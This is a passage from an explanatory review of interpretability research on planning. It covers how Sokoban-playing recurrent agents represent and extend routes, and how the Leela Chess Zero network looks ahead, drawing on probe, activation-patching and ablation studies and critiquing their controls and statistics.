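Another possible explanation is that the edit helps only by delaying the agent's first push, because the agent can solve these levels if it has more time. Random vectors are a reasonable check, since they should delay the agent too, but a vector that delays it without otherwise disturbing it would be a better check.

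### Edits on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their edits on the hard Boxoban levels. They changed the arrow on the square where a box or the agent was standing, and counted how often the agent's behaviour changed to match. They tried several values of $a$ and kept the most effective ones, which were 30 for box arrows and 10 for agent arrows.

The group's definition of a causally represented plan requires the agent to follow the edited plan. On average, edits to box arrows had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases and edits to agent arrows in 7.1%.

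The group found that many of the failed edits would have jammed a box. Suppose a box stands one square below the outer wall, and the edited plan is to push it up. Once the box is against the wall, the agent can't push it back down, because it would have to stand inside the wall. The box can only slide along the wall, and if there is no target there, the level can't be solved. In such cases, the agent usually doesn't make the push.

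The group therefore also reports a best-case effect. A box that was going to move right could be sent up, down or left instead. The average counts each of these attempts separately, while the best case counts the situation as a success if at least one of the three works without jamming the box. The best-case effect is 82.5% for box arrows and 20.7% for agent arrows.

However, at least one success is more likely in three attempts than in one, whatever causes the failures. If each attempt on a box arrow had an independent 49.3% chance of success, at least one of the three would succeed in $1 - 0.507^3$, or 87%, of situations. The same calculation for agent arrows gives 20%. Both are close to the reported best-case figures, so those figures don't show that jams explain the failures. Showing that would require separate success rates for pushes that jam a box and pushes that don't. The paper's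 results table doesn't include these rates or results for random vectors.

If the agent does resist pushes that would jam a box, the network might be predicting where the edited arrow leads and rejecting it, which would be evidence that it evaluates its plans. The group suggests another explanation, that the network may have malfunctioned because they edited only the current square, while the activations at other squares still described the old route. Editing the whole route so that it leads to a jammed position would help to separate these explanations, because if the agent still refused, contradictory arrows would be an unlikely reason.

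### What happens when the edit stops

The DRC carries its state from move to move, so an edited plan could last after the researchers stop editing. Whether it does seems to depend on how good the plan is. In the level with two equally good paths, the unedited agent set off to the right and then turned back. When Taufeeque and colleagues added agent arrows along one path on the first step only, the agent followed that path to the end without the detour.

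In a nearly empty level, they used box arrows to lay out a roundabout route and kept editing for the first four steps. The agent followed the arrows while the editing lasted. On the fifth step, without the edit, it worked out a simpler route and abandoned the rest of the roundabout one. They report that the agent usually does this when they stop enforcing a poor plan.

So the edit changes the route, but something it doesn't change still makes the network search for a better one. This could be a represented objective, such as getting a particular box onto a particular target. The roundabout route would then be only a means to that objective, and the network would replace it as soon as it could.

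But a network without any such objective might do the same. It receives the encoded board again at every tick, and if it keeps growing arrows from the boxes and targets on the board, a short route will form again and may displace the long one. The preference for short routes could be part of how the arrows grow. Both explanations predict that the agent returns to a good route, so the replanning isn't evidence for one over the other. It does show that something besides the decoded route affects the agent's behaviour.

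Bush and colleagues' main experiment can't settle this either, because they kept adding the NEVER vectors until the end of the episode. If they had stopped early, the agent might well have turned back to the short route while it was still shorter. A more informative experiment would change which target a box is meant for and check whether the route the network rebuilds leads to the new target. Taufeeque and colleagues edited probes for the next box and the next target, but the effects were much weaker, as the section on targets discusses.

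### Handmade levels or standard ones

The two papers appeared at about the same time and share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, but they disagree about what counts as a good test. Taufeeque and colleagues say that Bush and colleagues ran their edits on toy levels, and consider their own test more rigorous because it uses 24,000 data points from difficult standard levels. They also say that their more precise edit is necessary to see any effect on those levels, but their main results don't compare it with the simpler edit.

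The objection has some merit. In the handmade levels, both routes lead to a solution, and the rest of the level is easy. When three boxes already stand next to their targets, sending the fourth the long way only adds a few steps. On a hard level, most alternative pushes may ruin the solution, so the edit has to overcome everything else in the network that favours the right push. The handmade levels are also less varied than their number suggests, since each set of 200 contains only 25 designs.

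The handmade levels allow a stricter test, though, because the researchers know both solutions in advance and can check whether the agent carries out the whole of the intended one. The test on hard levels checks only whether the agent's behaviour changes to match one arrow, so an agent that followed the arrow and then moved aimlessly could still count as a success.

For this reason, the 98.8% and the 7.1% for agent routes are hardly comparable. Still, Bush and colleagues found agent routes easier to change than box routes, while Taufeeque and colleagues found them much harder. The most likely reason for this reversal is that the agent is doing different things when the edits happen. In the levels where Bush and colleagues edited agent routes, the agent first has to walk to another part of the board, and the agent arrows alone determine how it gets there. On hard levels, the agent is often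 about to push a box, and the box arrows largely determine where it has to step. Taufeeque and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own handmade levels, where the agent follows box arrows when there are any and uses agent arrows as secondary guidance.

Neither test shows that the network uses the distant parts of its plan. The edits on hard levels changed arrows only where a box or the agent already stood. Bush and colleagues edited squares further along the short route, but they don't report how the effect depends on distance. A probe can predict pushes 50 steps ahead, but nobody has shown that changing an arrow that far ahead changes the later push.

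### Why a probe can miss its mark

In their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues offer another reason why edits based on probes fail. They argue that the probes put weight on path channels, which drive the agent's moves, and also on channels that only correlate with the plan. Weight on the correlated channels harms editing but not prediction, since a channel that always rises and falls with the plan can still be used to predict it.

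Suppose one channel drives the push, and a second channel always has the same value as the first but has no effect on the push. Probes with weights $(4, 0)$ and $(1, 3)$ then give identical scores on every board the agent meets, so accuracy tests can't distinguish them. If we use the smallest-change formula to raise each probe's score by 8, the first probe's edit raises the driving channel by 2, while the second's raises it by only 0.8 and raises the idle channel by 2.4. Each probe reads the new arrow equally clearly after its own edit, but the second edit changes the driving channel less than half as much. A stronger edit would make up for this, but it would also push the idle channel far outside its normal range, which might disrupt other parts of the network.

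This probably explains more about agent arrows than about box arrows. For agent moves, editing the path channels directly worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% at best for the probe. For box moves the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%, and the difference was within the margin of error. The comparison is also loose, because the later paper mostly uses medium levels and the probe results come from hard ones. Some of the remaining failures on agent moves occurred because the tests included moments when the agent was pushing a box, when the agent channels don't influence its next move.

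## How the Sokoban network builds its plan

Probes find arrows in the network's activations, and edits show that the agent follows some of them, but neither method shows how the network produces the arrows. To find out, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the weights of their DRC(3,3) network in the path-channel paper (ICLR 2026). They call the result a partial reverse-engineering.

### What the channels represent

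Some of the network's 96 channels are path channels, in which a high activation at a square means "move in this direction from here". If the channel for pushing boxes down is active at B2, the agent will push a box on B2 down. Some path channels use large negative values for this instead of large positive ones.

The group inspected all 96 channels and sorted them by hand:

| Group | Channels | What a strong activation marks |
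|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | a square off which the agent will push a box up (3 channels), down (6), left (5) or right (6) |
| Agent movement | 10 | a square from which the agent will step in one direction |
| Combined | 29 | planned moves in several directions at once |
| Next action | 8 | the move the agent is about to make |
| Entity | 8 | targets, and in some channels also boxes or the agent |
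| No label | 21 | nothing the researchers could identify |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Each direction has several channels, partly because short-term and long-term channels are separate. The copies also help a path spread, because a "down" channel in each layer lets it grow by several squares in one tick.

To check the labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activation at a square from 17 simple features. Five describe the current board, such as whether the square holds a box, and 12 describe what the agent will do next or later. For the box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the activations, compared with 21% for predictions from the five board features alone. For the agent channels, including the next-action ones, the figures were 51% and 13%. The board-only prediction is the closest the group has come to the raw-board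 baseline missing from its 2024 probing results, but it is linear, a weakness it shares with the baseline Bush and colleagues used.

For the entity channels, the board features alone gave a correlation of 71%, and adding information about future moves raised it only to 77%, so these channels mostly record what is visible. For the 21 unlabelled channels, the same addition raised the correlation from 16% to 40%, which suggests that they also contain some information about future moves.

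The researchers then disrupted what different groups of channels had stored from earlier moves. Disrupting the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. To control for group size, they also disrupted a random 37 of the path channels, which still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. This suggests that the channels that have to carry information from one move to the next are mostly the path channels. The network may still need the other 37 within a move. Judging by the counts, they include the next-action channels, which the network recomputes for every move, and the entity channels, which it can refill from the board.

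The edits to box channels mentioned in the last section worked in 86.3% of cases, and edits to the next-action channels worked in 98.9% to 99.7%. The next-action result is weak evidence about planning because these channels are the last stage before the output, but it shows where the network turns its map of arrows into a single move.

A network can spread one concept over many channels, so Taufeeque and colleagues tested in 2024 whether single channels were too crude a unit. They used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to re-express activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Every interpretable feature they found already existed as a single channel, and the channels predicted the agent's next action better than the autoencoder features did.

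### Two equal routes on a small board

The four-by-four room from the section on controls has the agent on A1, the box on B2, the target on D4, a wall on C3 and two equally short routes for the box. Taufeeque and colleagues studied their network on a similar level, also with two equally good routes. The account below applies the order of events they found to this smaller board.

The encoder starts the path segments with filters that respond to boxes and targets in particular positions and put the first arrows next to both. On B2, the "down" and "right" channels both become active, since the box could leave either way. The last push onto D4 must come from C4, going right, or from D3, going down, so those squares get arrows too.

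Plan-extension kernels then lengthen the segments. A kernel is the small grid of weights with which one channel feeds another. The linear extension kernels connect channels for the same direction at neighbouring squares. If "down" is active on B2, they raise "down" on B3, the square where the box would arrive. They also work in reverse. If "down" is active on D3, they raise "down" on D2, from which a box could have come. One round of extension in each direction completes both routes:

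| | Down, then right | Right, then down |
|---|---|---|
| Started at the box | B2 down | B2 right |
| Added forwards | B3 down | C2 right |
| Added backwards | B4 right | D2 down |
| Started at the target | C4 right | D3 down |

Here the pieces happen to meet at the corners. On longer routes the network also needs turn kernels, which let an active "down" on one square raise "left" or "right" on the next. Their weights are much smaller than those of the linear kernels, so a path tends to continue straight until something stops it. Extension also leaves stray arrows, such as "down" on D1, above D2. These are harmless unless a box gets there, because an arrow only shows where a box would go from that square.

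Now B2 has two arrows, and the box can follow only one. The network settles this with a mechanism that the group calls winner-takes-all. At every square, each short-term channel reinforces the channels for its own direction and suppresses the others. Let $d$ and $r$ be the activations of "down" and "right" on B2, and suppose that in each round

$$d' = 1.6\,d - 0.5\,r, \qquad r' = 1.5\,r - 0.5\,d,$$

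with both values kept between 0 and 1. These weights are invented, but as in the real network, "down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right" does. Starting from a tie, the values develop as follows:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

When two routes are tied, a small bias decides between them. In the level the researchers studied, the two routes began with similar activations, and the slightly stronger one switched the other off within the first few moves. When the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active, so the suppression comes from those kernels, at least in that level.

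The bias could also spoil the test on tied routes, because a network that prefers "down" may make the same choice in most ties.

Once "right" is weaker than "down" on B2, the extension kernels weaken the rest of the "right" route and strengthen the "down" route. The network then converts the box route into a route for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand on the square above it, so the network copies the "down" arrow on B2 into an agent channel, shifted up to B1. The agent channels' own extension kernels then connect the agent on A1 to B1 with an arrow pointing right.

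Four of the next-action channels then keep only the arrow on the agent's square, partly by subtracting box arrows from agent arrows. The network takes the maximum of each of these channels over the board and copies it to every square of a matching channel in a second set of four. The final layers compute the move from this second set. The agent steps right to B1.

When the agent or a box moves, the encoder receives the new board. Its filters for agents and boxes mostly have the opposite sign to the plan, so they cancel the arrows that the agent has just used. This cancellation also lets the network move on to a second push from the same square. The long-term channel for the second push feeds its short-term channel throughout, but the short-term channel for the first push blocks the transfer through the gate $j$ until the agent makes that push.

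### Backing out of a dead end

Paths that mostly go straight often run into walls. In the group's example, on a 20×20 level, a path grows backwards from the target to a junction, where it could continue up the board or turn. It continues up because the linear kernels are stronger than the turn kernels. It then hits a wall, turns right and hits another wall.

At that second wall, the output gate $o$ becomes strongly negative. In a standard LSTM, this gate lies between 0 and 1 and only controls how much of the memory passes through. In the DRC it ranges from −1 to 1, so it can also reverse the memory's sign. The path channel therefore gets a negative value at the wall, and the extension kernels spread this value back along the path as they would a positive one. As the path weakens, the turn at the junction becomes the stronger option, and the path that grows from it meets the one coming from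 the box.

When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the network drew its route through the wall. In a larger test on 512 levels, they chose moments when an arrow next to a square with a negative value had lost more than half its strength in one step. Forcing that value to be positive stopped the arrow from weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones.

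Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the short-term channels also use negative values for competition between directions and for avoiding pushes that jam a box. That is plausible, but they didn't repeat the test without those cases. The test also checks only whether a neighbouring arrow survives, not whether the network ends up with a different route.

When a path fails, the network weakens that path's arrows until another path can replace it. Unlike a backtracking search program, it does not save positions so that it can return to them and try another branch.

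### Making the network solve larger boards

This account explains why the network failed on zig-zag levels more than 15 squares wide. On large boards, the group saw activations in the path channels fade as a path got longer, so the network can't extend a path by more than 10 to 15 squares, even with more computation.

The researchers therefore multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, without retraining. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 squares wide and a 40×40 version of the level with the dead end. It had previously failed that level at both 30×30 and 40×40.

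Few findings about this network have been tested as directly, since a diagnosis made from the channels led to a change that worked. But with a scaling factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40×40 level got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels also worked less well than scaling all the kernels between hidden states. If fading arrows were the whole problem, scaling the path channels' kernels alone should probably have been enough, so other channels seem to help maintain a long route.

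### Part of a transition model

The DRC has no built-in model of the game, but Taufeeque and colleagues argue that its kernels contain part of one, which they call a transition model. A push to the right moves a box from $(\text{row}, \text{column})$ to $(\text{row}, \text{column}+1)$. The forward extension kernel for "right" has its main weight one square to the side, so it moves activation in the same way. The kernels for the other three directions encode the corresponding changes of position.

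The network has also learned that walls block moves, which is why the values there are negative, and that the agent pushes boxes from behind, which is why the box arrows shift to agent arrows.

The kernels extend each route from square to square, so the network can predict where a route leads without predicting the whole board after a push. A full model of Sokoban would also predict that board, including what the moved box now blocks. After a real move, the network gets the new position from its input.

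The clear pattern of weight moving one square in one direction comes from averaging the kernels over many channels. When the researchers plotted the individual kernels between the "down" channels, most did not show it.

### How far the account extends

Most of the analysis concerns one network. To see whether the same structures appear in others, the group trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different random starting points. An automatic method labelled a channel as a path channel if the channel predicted future movements in some direction with an AUC above 0.95. It found 28 to 36 path channels in each of the four, including a few long-term ones. The averaged extension kernels looked alike in all the networks, and most showed the winner-takes-all pattern.

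The labels from this method are rough. On the main network, it identified box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%. The other networks were also checked by reading averaged kernels, and the edits and ablations that support the account in the main network have not been repeated on them.

The group also traced when the competition between directions developed. For saved copies of the main network, they compared the average weight $s$ with which a direction's channels feed themselves and the average weight $x$ with which they feed other directions:

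$$\frac{s - x}{|s| + |x|}.$$

The measure rose from −1 to 1 between about 10 and 19 million training steps, within the first 1% of training. It equals 1 whenever $s$ is positive and $x$ is negative, however small they are, so it shows when the pattern appeared but not when it reached full strength. The weights kept growing long afterwards. Most of the benefit from thinking steps also appeared early in training, which is compatible with this timing.

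### Is it search?

Bush and colleagues described planning in their own DRC as parallelized bidirectional search. The weights of the FAR.AI network support one part of this account, because separate kernels extend paths forwards and backwards, everywhere on the board at once.

In 2024, however, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that their network does not search, because they found neither rival plans held at the same time nor a mechanism for comparing them. They also trained probes to predict the network's value estimate from single squares. The probes explained between 41% and 79% of the variation, depending on the layer, but nothing in their outputs looked like separate values for different routes.

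The path channels supply much of what was missing. On the level with two equal routes, the network represents both routes for the same box and then suppresses one. The group's earlier box probes could easily have hidden this. They assign each square one direction, so a square with two active arrows would show only the stronger.

The network's evaluation of routes is harder to find. In one experiment, the researchers started the network with two half-built routes for a box, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each was two squares from completion, the network chose the longer one, whose arrows arrived with higher activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. The network therefore doesn't seem to compare lengths, and usually takes short routes because they connect sooner. The group's conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a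 neural network that plans* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues), accordingly list "sort of a value function" among the parts they identified. The section on targets discusses whether that amounts to an objective.

The lack of a value comparison doesn't rule out search, though. Breadth-first search explores all positions one move away, then all positions two moves away, and so on. It finds a shortest route without scoring any, because the first route to arrive is the shortest. Such an algorithm would hardly count as search under the 2024 definition, which suggests that the definition is too narrow. The network routes a single box in a similar way, so it seems fair to call this search, although its paths grow from both ends and it doesn't guarantee a shortest route.

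It is much less clear that the network searches over solutions to a whole level, where the difficulty lies in the order of the pushes and in how one box affects another. In one example from Bush and colleagues, their network gave up a short route because it would have cut the agent off from another box. No wall blocked that route, so pruning at obstacles doesn't explain the change. Taufeeque and colleagues, who write of a "planning-like algorithm", say they can't explain how or when their agent switches between boxes. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, then another, then the first again, which saves walking. They also can't explain why moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes makes the network choose a different plan.

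## Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner and colleagues studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero. Unlike the Sokoban networks, it has no memory to carry plans from one move to the next, so it must do any look-ahead from scratch in a single pass through its layers.

Jenner and colleagues switched off the program's tree search and used only the network's policy. A bot that plays this way with a slightly smaller version of the network has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is far above most amateurs but clearly below the best human players.

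### One vector per square

Leela's network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It has one position for each of the 64 squares, where a language model has one for each token of text. Each square has its own vector of 768 numbers, which 15 layers update in turn. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that determines how much information moves from the second square to the first. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, and the whole network has about 1.5 million. The layer then processes each square's vector separately.

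The network's final score for a move depends on only two vectors, those of the squares the piece leaves and lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed from this that the network might also store future moves in the vectors of their squares.

Leela's developers trained this version on the results of tree searches that an earlier model had run, so it learned to guess in one pass which move a search would favour. It could do that by looking ahead, but training would equally reward any shortcut that gave the same answer.

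The original network takes the current position and earlier positions from the game as input. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to use only the current position, because their experiments required altered positions and it is hard to construct a plausible history for them. The fine-tuned network played as well as the original.

### What the puzzle filter selects

In the paper's main example, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. Once the pawn has left the h-file, White's rook moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of this rook move. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third move of the puzzle and White's second.

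The 22,500 puzzles that Leela could solve and a weaker network could not are 2.5% of the initial set of Lichess puzzles. Each puzzle comes with its principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides, which had to be at least three moves long. The weaker network, Little Demon 2, has 390,000 parameters, compared with Leela's 109 million. The dataset excludes puzzles where the weaker network gave more than 10% probability to any of the moves the solver has to find, or where Leela gave less than 50% to any of them. It also excludes puzzles where the weaker network gave less than 50% to the opponent's reply, so that the reply would be nearly forced.

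The results therefore describe how Leela finds hard, forced wins, but not how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. In an online post about the project, Jenner and colleagues report that their early results on unfiltered puzzles were noisy and often small, and became much clearer once they removed the puzzles that the weak network could solve. They suspect that pattern matching is enough to solve many of the easier puzzles.

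The filter also favours sacrifices. The first and second moves land on the same square in 83% of the remaining puzzles, as when the pawn takes the knight on g6, compared with 47% of the original collection. The main results are generally much weaker in the other 17% of the filtered puzzles.

Jenner and colleagues explain in the published version of their paper that they kept only solved puzzles because each has one correct continuation to look for inside the network, whereas a failed puzzle has many possible wrong ones. But this choice excludes cases where look-ahead goes wrong. It also excludes any cases where the network looks ahead correctly but a learned preference for another move prevails.

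The filter does not guarantee the main finding, though. It requires Leela to find the rook move once the pawn has taken the knight, but it doesn't require Leela's activations at the start to contain any information about that move.

### Patching the third move's square

Activation patching tests whether the network's choice depends on what it stores at a particular square. Jenner and colleagues run Leela on the puzzle and on a corrupted copy in which the best move no longer works. They run the original puzzle again, but replace the vector of one square in one layer with the vector from the corrupted run. If this lowers the probability of the winning move, the network's choice depended on information at that square that the corruption had changed.

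The corruption has to be subtle, so for each puzzle a program generates a few hundred altered positions by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. It keeps those that reduce Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but barely affect the weak network, then chooses the one that changes the weak network's move probabilities the least. In the knight puzzle the change is on h6, on the file where the rook would give mate, so it probably blocks the rook.

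Jenner and colleagues measure the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the winning move. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowers the log odds by 1.88 on average. For comparison, they looked at the remaining squares in each puzzle and picked the one whose patching lowered the log odds most. They left out the corrupted square and the first move's landing square, which are bound to matter. Even though they picked the comparison square after seeing the results, patching it lowers the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

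| Probability before patching | After losing 0.55 | After losing 1.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 13% |
| 90% | 84% | 58% |

So the same loss can change the network's move or leave it in place, depending on how confident the network was.

The most important square changes from layer to layer. In the knight puzzle, patching h6 has the largest effect in the early layers, h4 becomes important in the middle layers, and g6 has the largest effect in the last layers. We would expect this order if the network detected the open file, computed that the rook could give mate on h4, and used that result to select the knight move.

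The squares of the opponent's reply matter much less. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse. They are also unsure why the network seems to store moves mainly on the squares where pieces land rather than the squares they leave.

Patching doesn't reveal what the network stores on h4. It might store that the rook will move there two moves from now, or that a rook there would give mate if the h-pawn were gone, which is a fact about the current position. Either would make h4 important, but only the first is a step in a sequence.

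### Heads that connect the moves

If the network uses the rook move to choose the knight move, some part of it must carry that information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time and found that one, L12H12, mattered much more than the others. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights is the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. They describe this as moving information "backward in time".

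They then set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. One number out of 1.5 million can change the network's decision, but in most puzzles it doesn't, so the network must usually have other ways to connect the two moves. In puzzles where the first two moves landed on different squares, zeroing the other 4,095 weights had a larger effect than zeroing this one.

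Other heads seem to compute what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop and 29 that follow a rook. If the third move is a rook move, they block the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook lands, except to the square it came from. The network can then still represent the move but can't use these heads to determine what the rook would attack. In 60% of puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the winning move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the information from a random square, had little effect.

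This test used only puzzles that continue beyond the third move, so that there were still consequences to work out. The damage depends on which piece will move to h4. This is good evidence of look-ahead because it would be hard to explain if the network had only marked h4 as an important square.

### The probe and its baselines

The third line of evidence is the bilinear probe for the third move's landing square. Its form follows the computation in L12H12, which compares two squares. Let $h_y$ be the activations at a candidate square $y$ and $h_{t_1}$ those at the first move's landing square. Apart from a constant, the probe's score for $y$ is

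$$l_y = (U h_y) \cdot (V h_{t_1}),$$

where $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices that reduce each vector from 768 numbers to 32. In the knight puzzle, it takes g6 as given, since this can be read off Leela's own output, computes a score for all 64 squares and should give the highest one to h4.

The probe reached 92% accuracy after layer 12 on puzzles it was not trained on. A second probe of the same form then predicted which square the piece comes from.

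The probe has 49,152 weights, compared with 160 for the Sokoban probes, and about three times as many weights as training puzzles. The 15% baseline from the randomly initialized network is therefore important. Picking one of 64 squares at random would be right 1.6% of the time, so even random layers preserve some useful information about the position. This baseline can't separate look-ahead from other learned features, as the section on controls explains.

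The most useful missing baseline is one that predicts later moves from the board and the first move. The probe already has access to the first move, and if the winning move is a knight sacrifice on g6, that alone narrows down what can follow. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) includes such a baseline for a very different network, an image model that plays chess by drawing its move on a picture of the board. Although the model is trained to produce only that one move, probes on its activations predicted the opponent's reply and the player's next move better than a baseline given a description of the board and the correct first move.

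That study also excluded the squares of earlier moves from the prediction, because the probe could otherwise score well just by finding the squares the model had marked. This matters most for the reply, which often lands on the same square as the first move. Both later moves were easiest to decode halfway through the network. These results make it more plausible that the Leela probe would also beat a stricter baseline, but that still needs to be tested on Leela.

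### Five and seven moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. It uses the same fine-tuned network and sorts the puzzles by which moves land on the same square.

How much a later move matters depends heavily on the two moves before it. For the fifth move, the results were as follows:

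| Third, fourth and fifth moves | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | strong |
| All three moves land on different squares | moderate |
| The opponent moves to a new square, and the player captures there | barely any |

The third and seventh moves follow a similar order, though the pattern is less clear for the seventh. The knight puzzle belongs to the first type. L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth move, and to a lesser extent from the seventh, mostly when the moves follow the pattern in the first row. Another head, L12H17, has a similar function in longer puzzles, mainly those that don't end in checkmate.

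These results suggest that the network reuses the same components at several depths, which favours some kind of general procedure over a separate method for each depth. But a procedure that simply played out the moves in order should not depend so much on which squares the moves share. The network's look-ahead seems to consist of parts that each handle a common type of move sequence.

Probes can decode the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves has no significant direct effect. In one group of puzzles, the fourth move of the line, which is the opponent's, was harder to decode than the fifth, which is the player's. If the network worked through the line one move at a time, we would expect the fourth move to be at least as easy to decode. The network may instead represent the player's next move without settling on the opponent's reply, perhaps because the same move works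 against several replies.

The seventh move is probably close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead. Patching its square has a small effect, and a probe for it does only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. The limit is uncertain, though, because Cruz had to relax the filter to get about 2,200 puzzles of this length. Leela had to give at least 50% probability to each of the first three moves but not to the later ones, and the weak network no longer had to give the opponent's reply a high probability. Leela may therefore have been following a different line in some puzzles, and a probe for the recorded seventh move would then fail however far ahead the network looked.

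### Two candidate moves

In all these puzzles, one line is clearly best, and Jenner and colleagues claim only look-ahead along that line, not search. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but the online post describes the evidence for this as anecdotal. The post also notes that a network could look ahead without much search by examining a single promising line and falling back on a move that looks safe if that line fails.

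Cruz looked for positions where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and where the replies and follow-ups were clear in both lines. Of about 4 million Lichess puzzles, around 600 met all the conditions. When Cruz patched the square of the second line's first move, the network became more likely to choose the first line, as expected. Patching the square of the second line's *third* move often had the same effect. The network thus represents a later move in each line, and both representations affect its choice.

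The reported groups contain only 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, and the effects vary between them. In many puzzles the two moves were not equally likely, which may explain why some effects were small.

Even a clear result would not show that the network weighs one line against the other. The policy turns the scores of all moves into probabilities that add up to 100%. Suppose two moves have equal scores and all others are negligible, so that each has 50%. If patching lowers the second move's score by 1, the first move rises to 73% even though its own score is unchanged. The network could therefore work out each line separately and compare them only in this last step. L12H12 is consistent with this in these puzzles, since it carries information from the third move to the first within each line but not between lines.

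### Tracing a larger network

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. It also has 15 layers, but 1,024 numbers per square and 32 heads per layer. They replaced the network's components with approximations built from many simpler features, only 30 of which are active at a square in each component, instead of training probes for chosen facts. They then switched features off one at a time to see which ones affected the probability of a given move, and how those features affected each other. This produced a map of the computation behind the move, which they call a reasoning pathway.

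They traced the knight puzzle again. In BT4, features on g6 represent the h-pawn's defence of that square, while a cluster of features on h4 represents the rook's attack. Features in the last layers carry information about the attack back to g6. This agrees with the earlier account, and it comes from a different network and a method that doesn't need the puzzle's third move as a label. But it is one example, and in some layers the approximations explain only slightly more than 60% of the variation in a component's output.

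To measure how separately the network computes different moves, Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of its top two moves. They report the overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both sets. The last column converts this into shared features out of 100.

| Positions | Overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
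| All | 7.05% | about 13 |
| Network confident in its first choice | 1.63% | about 3 |
| Network undecided | 8.39% | about 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | about 24 |

In positions where the network was confident, switching off a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, but later features for the other move by only 1.8%.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the network reasons about candidate moves in parallel. Some of this separation follows from the network's design, because each move's score comes from its own two squares, and the influential features gather on those squares in the later layers. If the network rejected one line because it had found a better one, features of the better line should influence those of the other. The influence between them is weak, which suggests that the network does little comparison internally and, as in the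 smaller network, mostly chooses when it converts the final scores into probabilities. The experiments covered only the network's two favourite moves, so they don't show how many moves it considers.

They don't measure how many moves ahead BT4 looks either. In a single pass, BT4 solved 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, 89.0% of mate-in-three and 70.7% of mate-in-five. A mate in five takes nine moves, counting both sides, but a network may find a strong first move without having worked out the mate. In the most complicated example, BT4 prefers a knight sacrifice, and the pathway includes features for opening a file, a later queen check and a likely reply by Black. A player would think of the same things, but whether the network connects them into one line is a matter of interpretation.

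### Learned patterns and the reason a move is best

A commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues objected that Leela may recognise patterns that span several moves. For example, it could have learned that a knight move to g6 is often strong when the king stands on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. Such a network would need to check whether the rook can move to h4, so patching h4 would damage its choice of move, and a probe could learn that the rook goes there next, even though the network had not predicted the position after the pawn's capture.

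The piece-movement heads are the best evidence against this objection, because they apply the general rules of rook movement to a rook on a square it hasn't reached yet. But a network could also use these heads to assemble a pattern. Cruz concedes that the experiments don't settle whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching, and suggests testing it on positions outside the training data or on chess with slightly changed rules. A network that works out consequences should do better on these tests than one that relies on stored patterns, at least as long as the pieces move as before.

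Even if the network does look ahead, it would still be unclear why it favors the knight move. It might choose moves because they lead to checkmate, or training might have strengthened whatever features went with the moves that earlier searches preferred. Jenner considers it quite unlikely that Leela contains a separate, changeable representation of its goal, and notes that a network could search without representing the objective of winning at chess.

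A chess network has little need for a separate representation of its goal. In Sokoban, the targets are in different places on each level, so the network has to read them from the board. The goal of chess never changes, so training can build it into every part of the network.

BT4 contains features that mark squares where its queen or rook could give mate. Other features, in the last layer, are active all over the board when the network predicts a win or a loss. These describe the whole position, so they can't be scores for separate lines of play.

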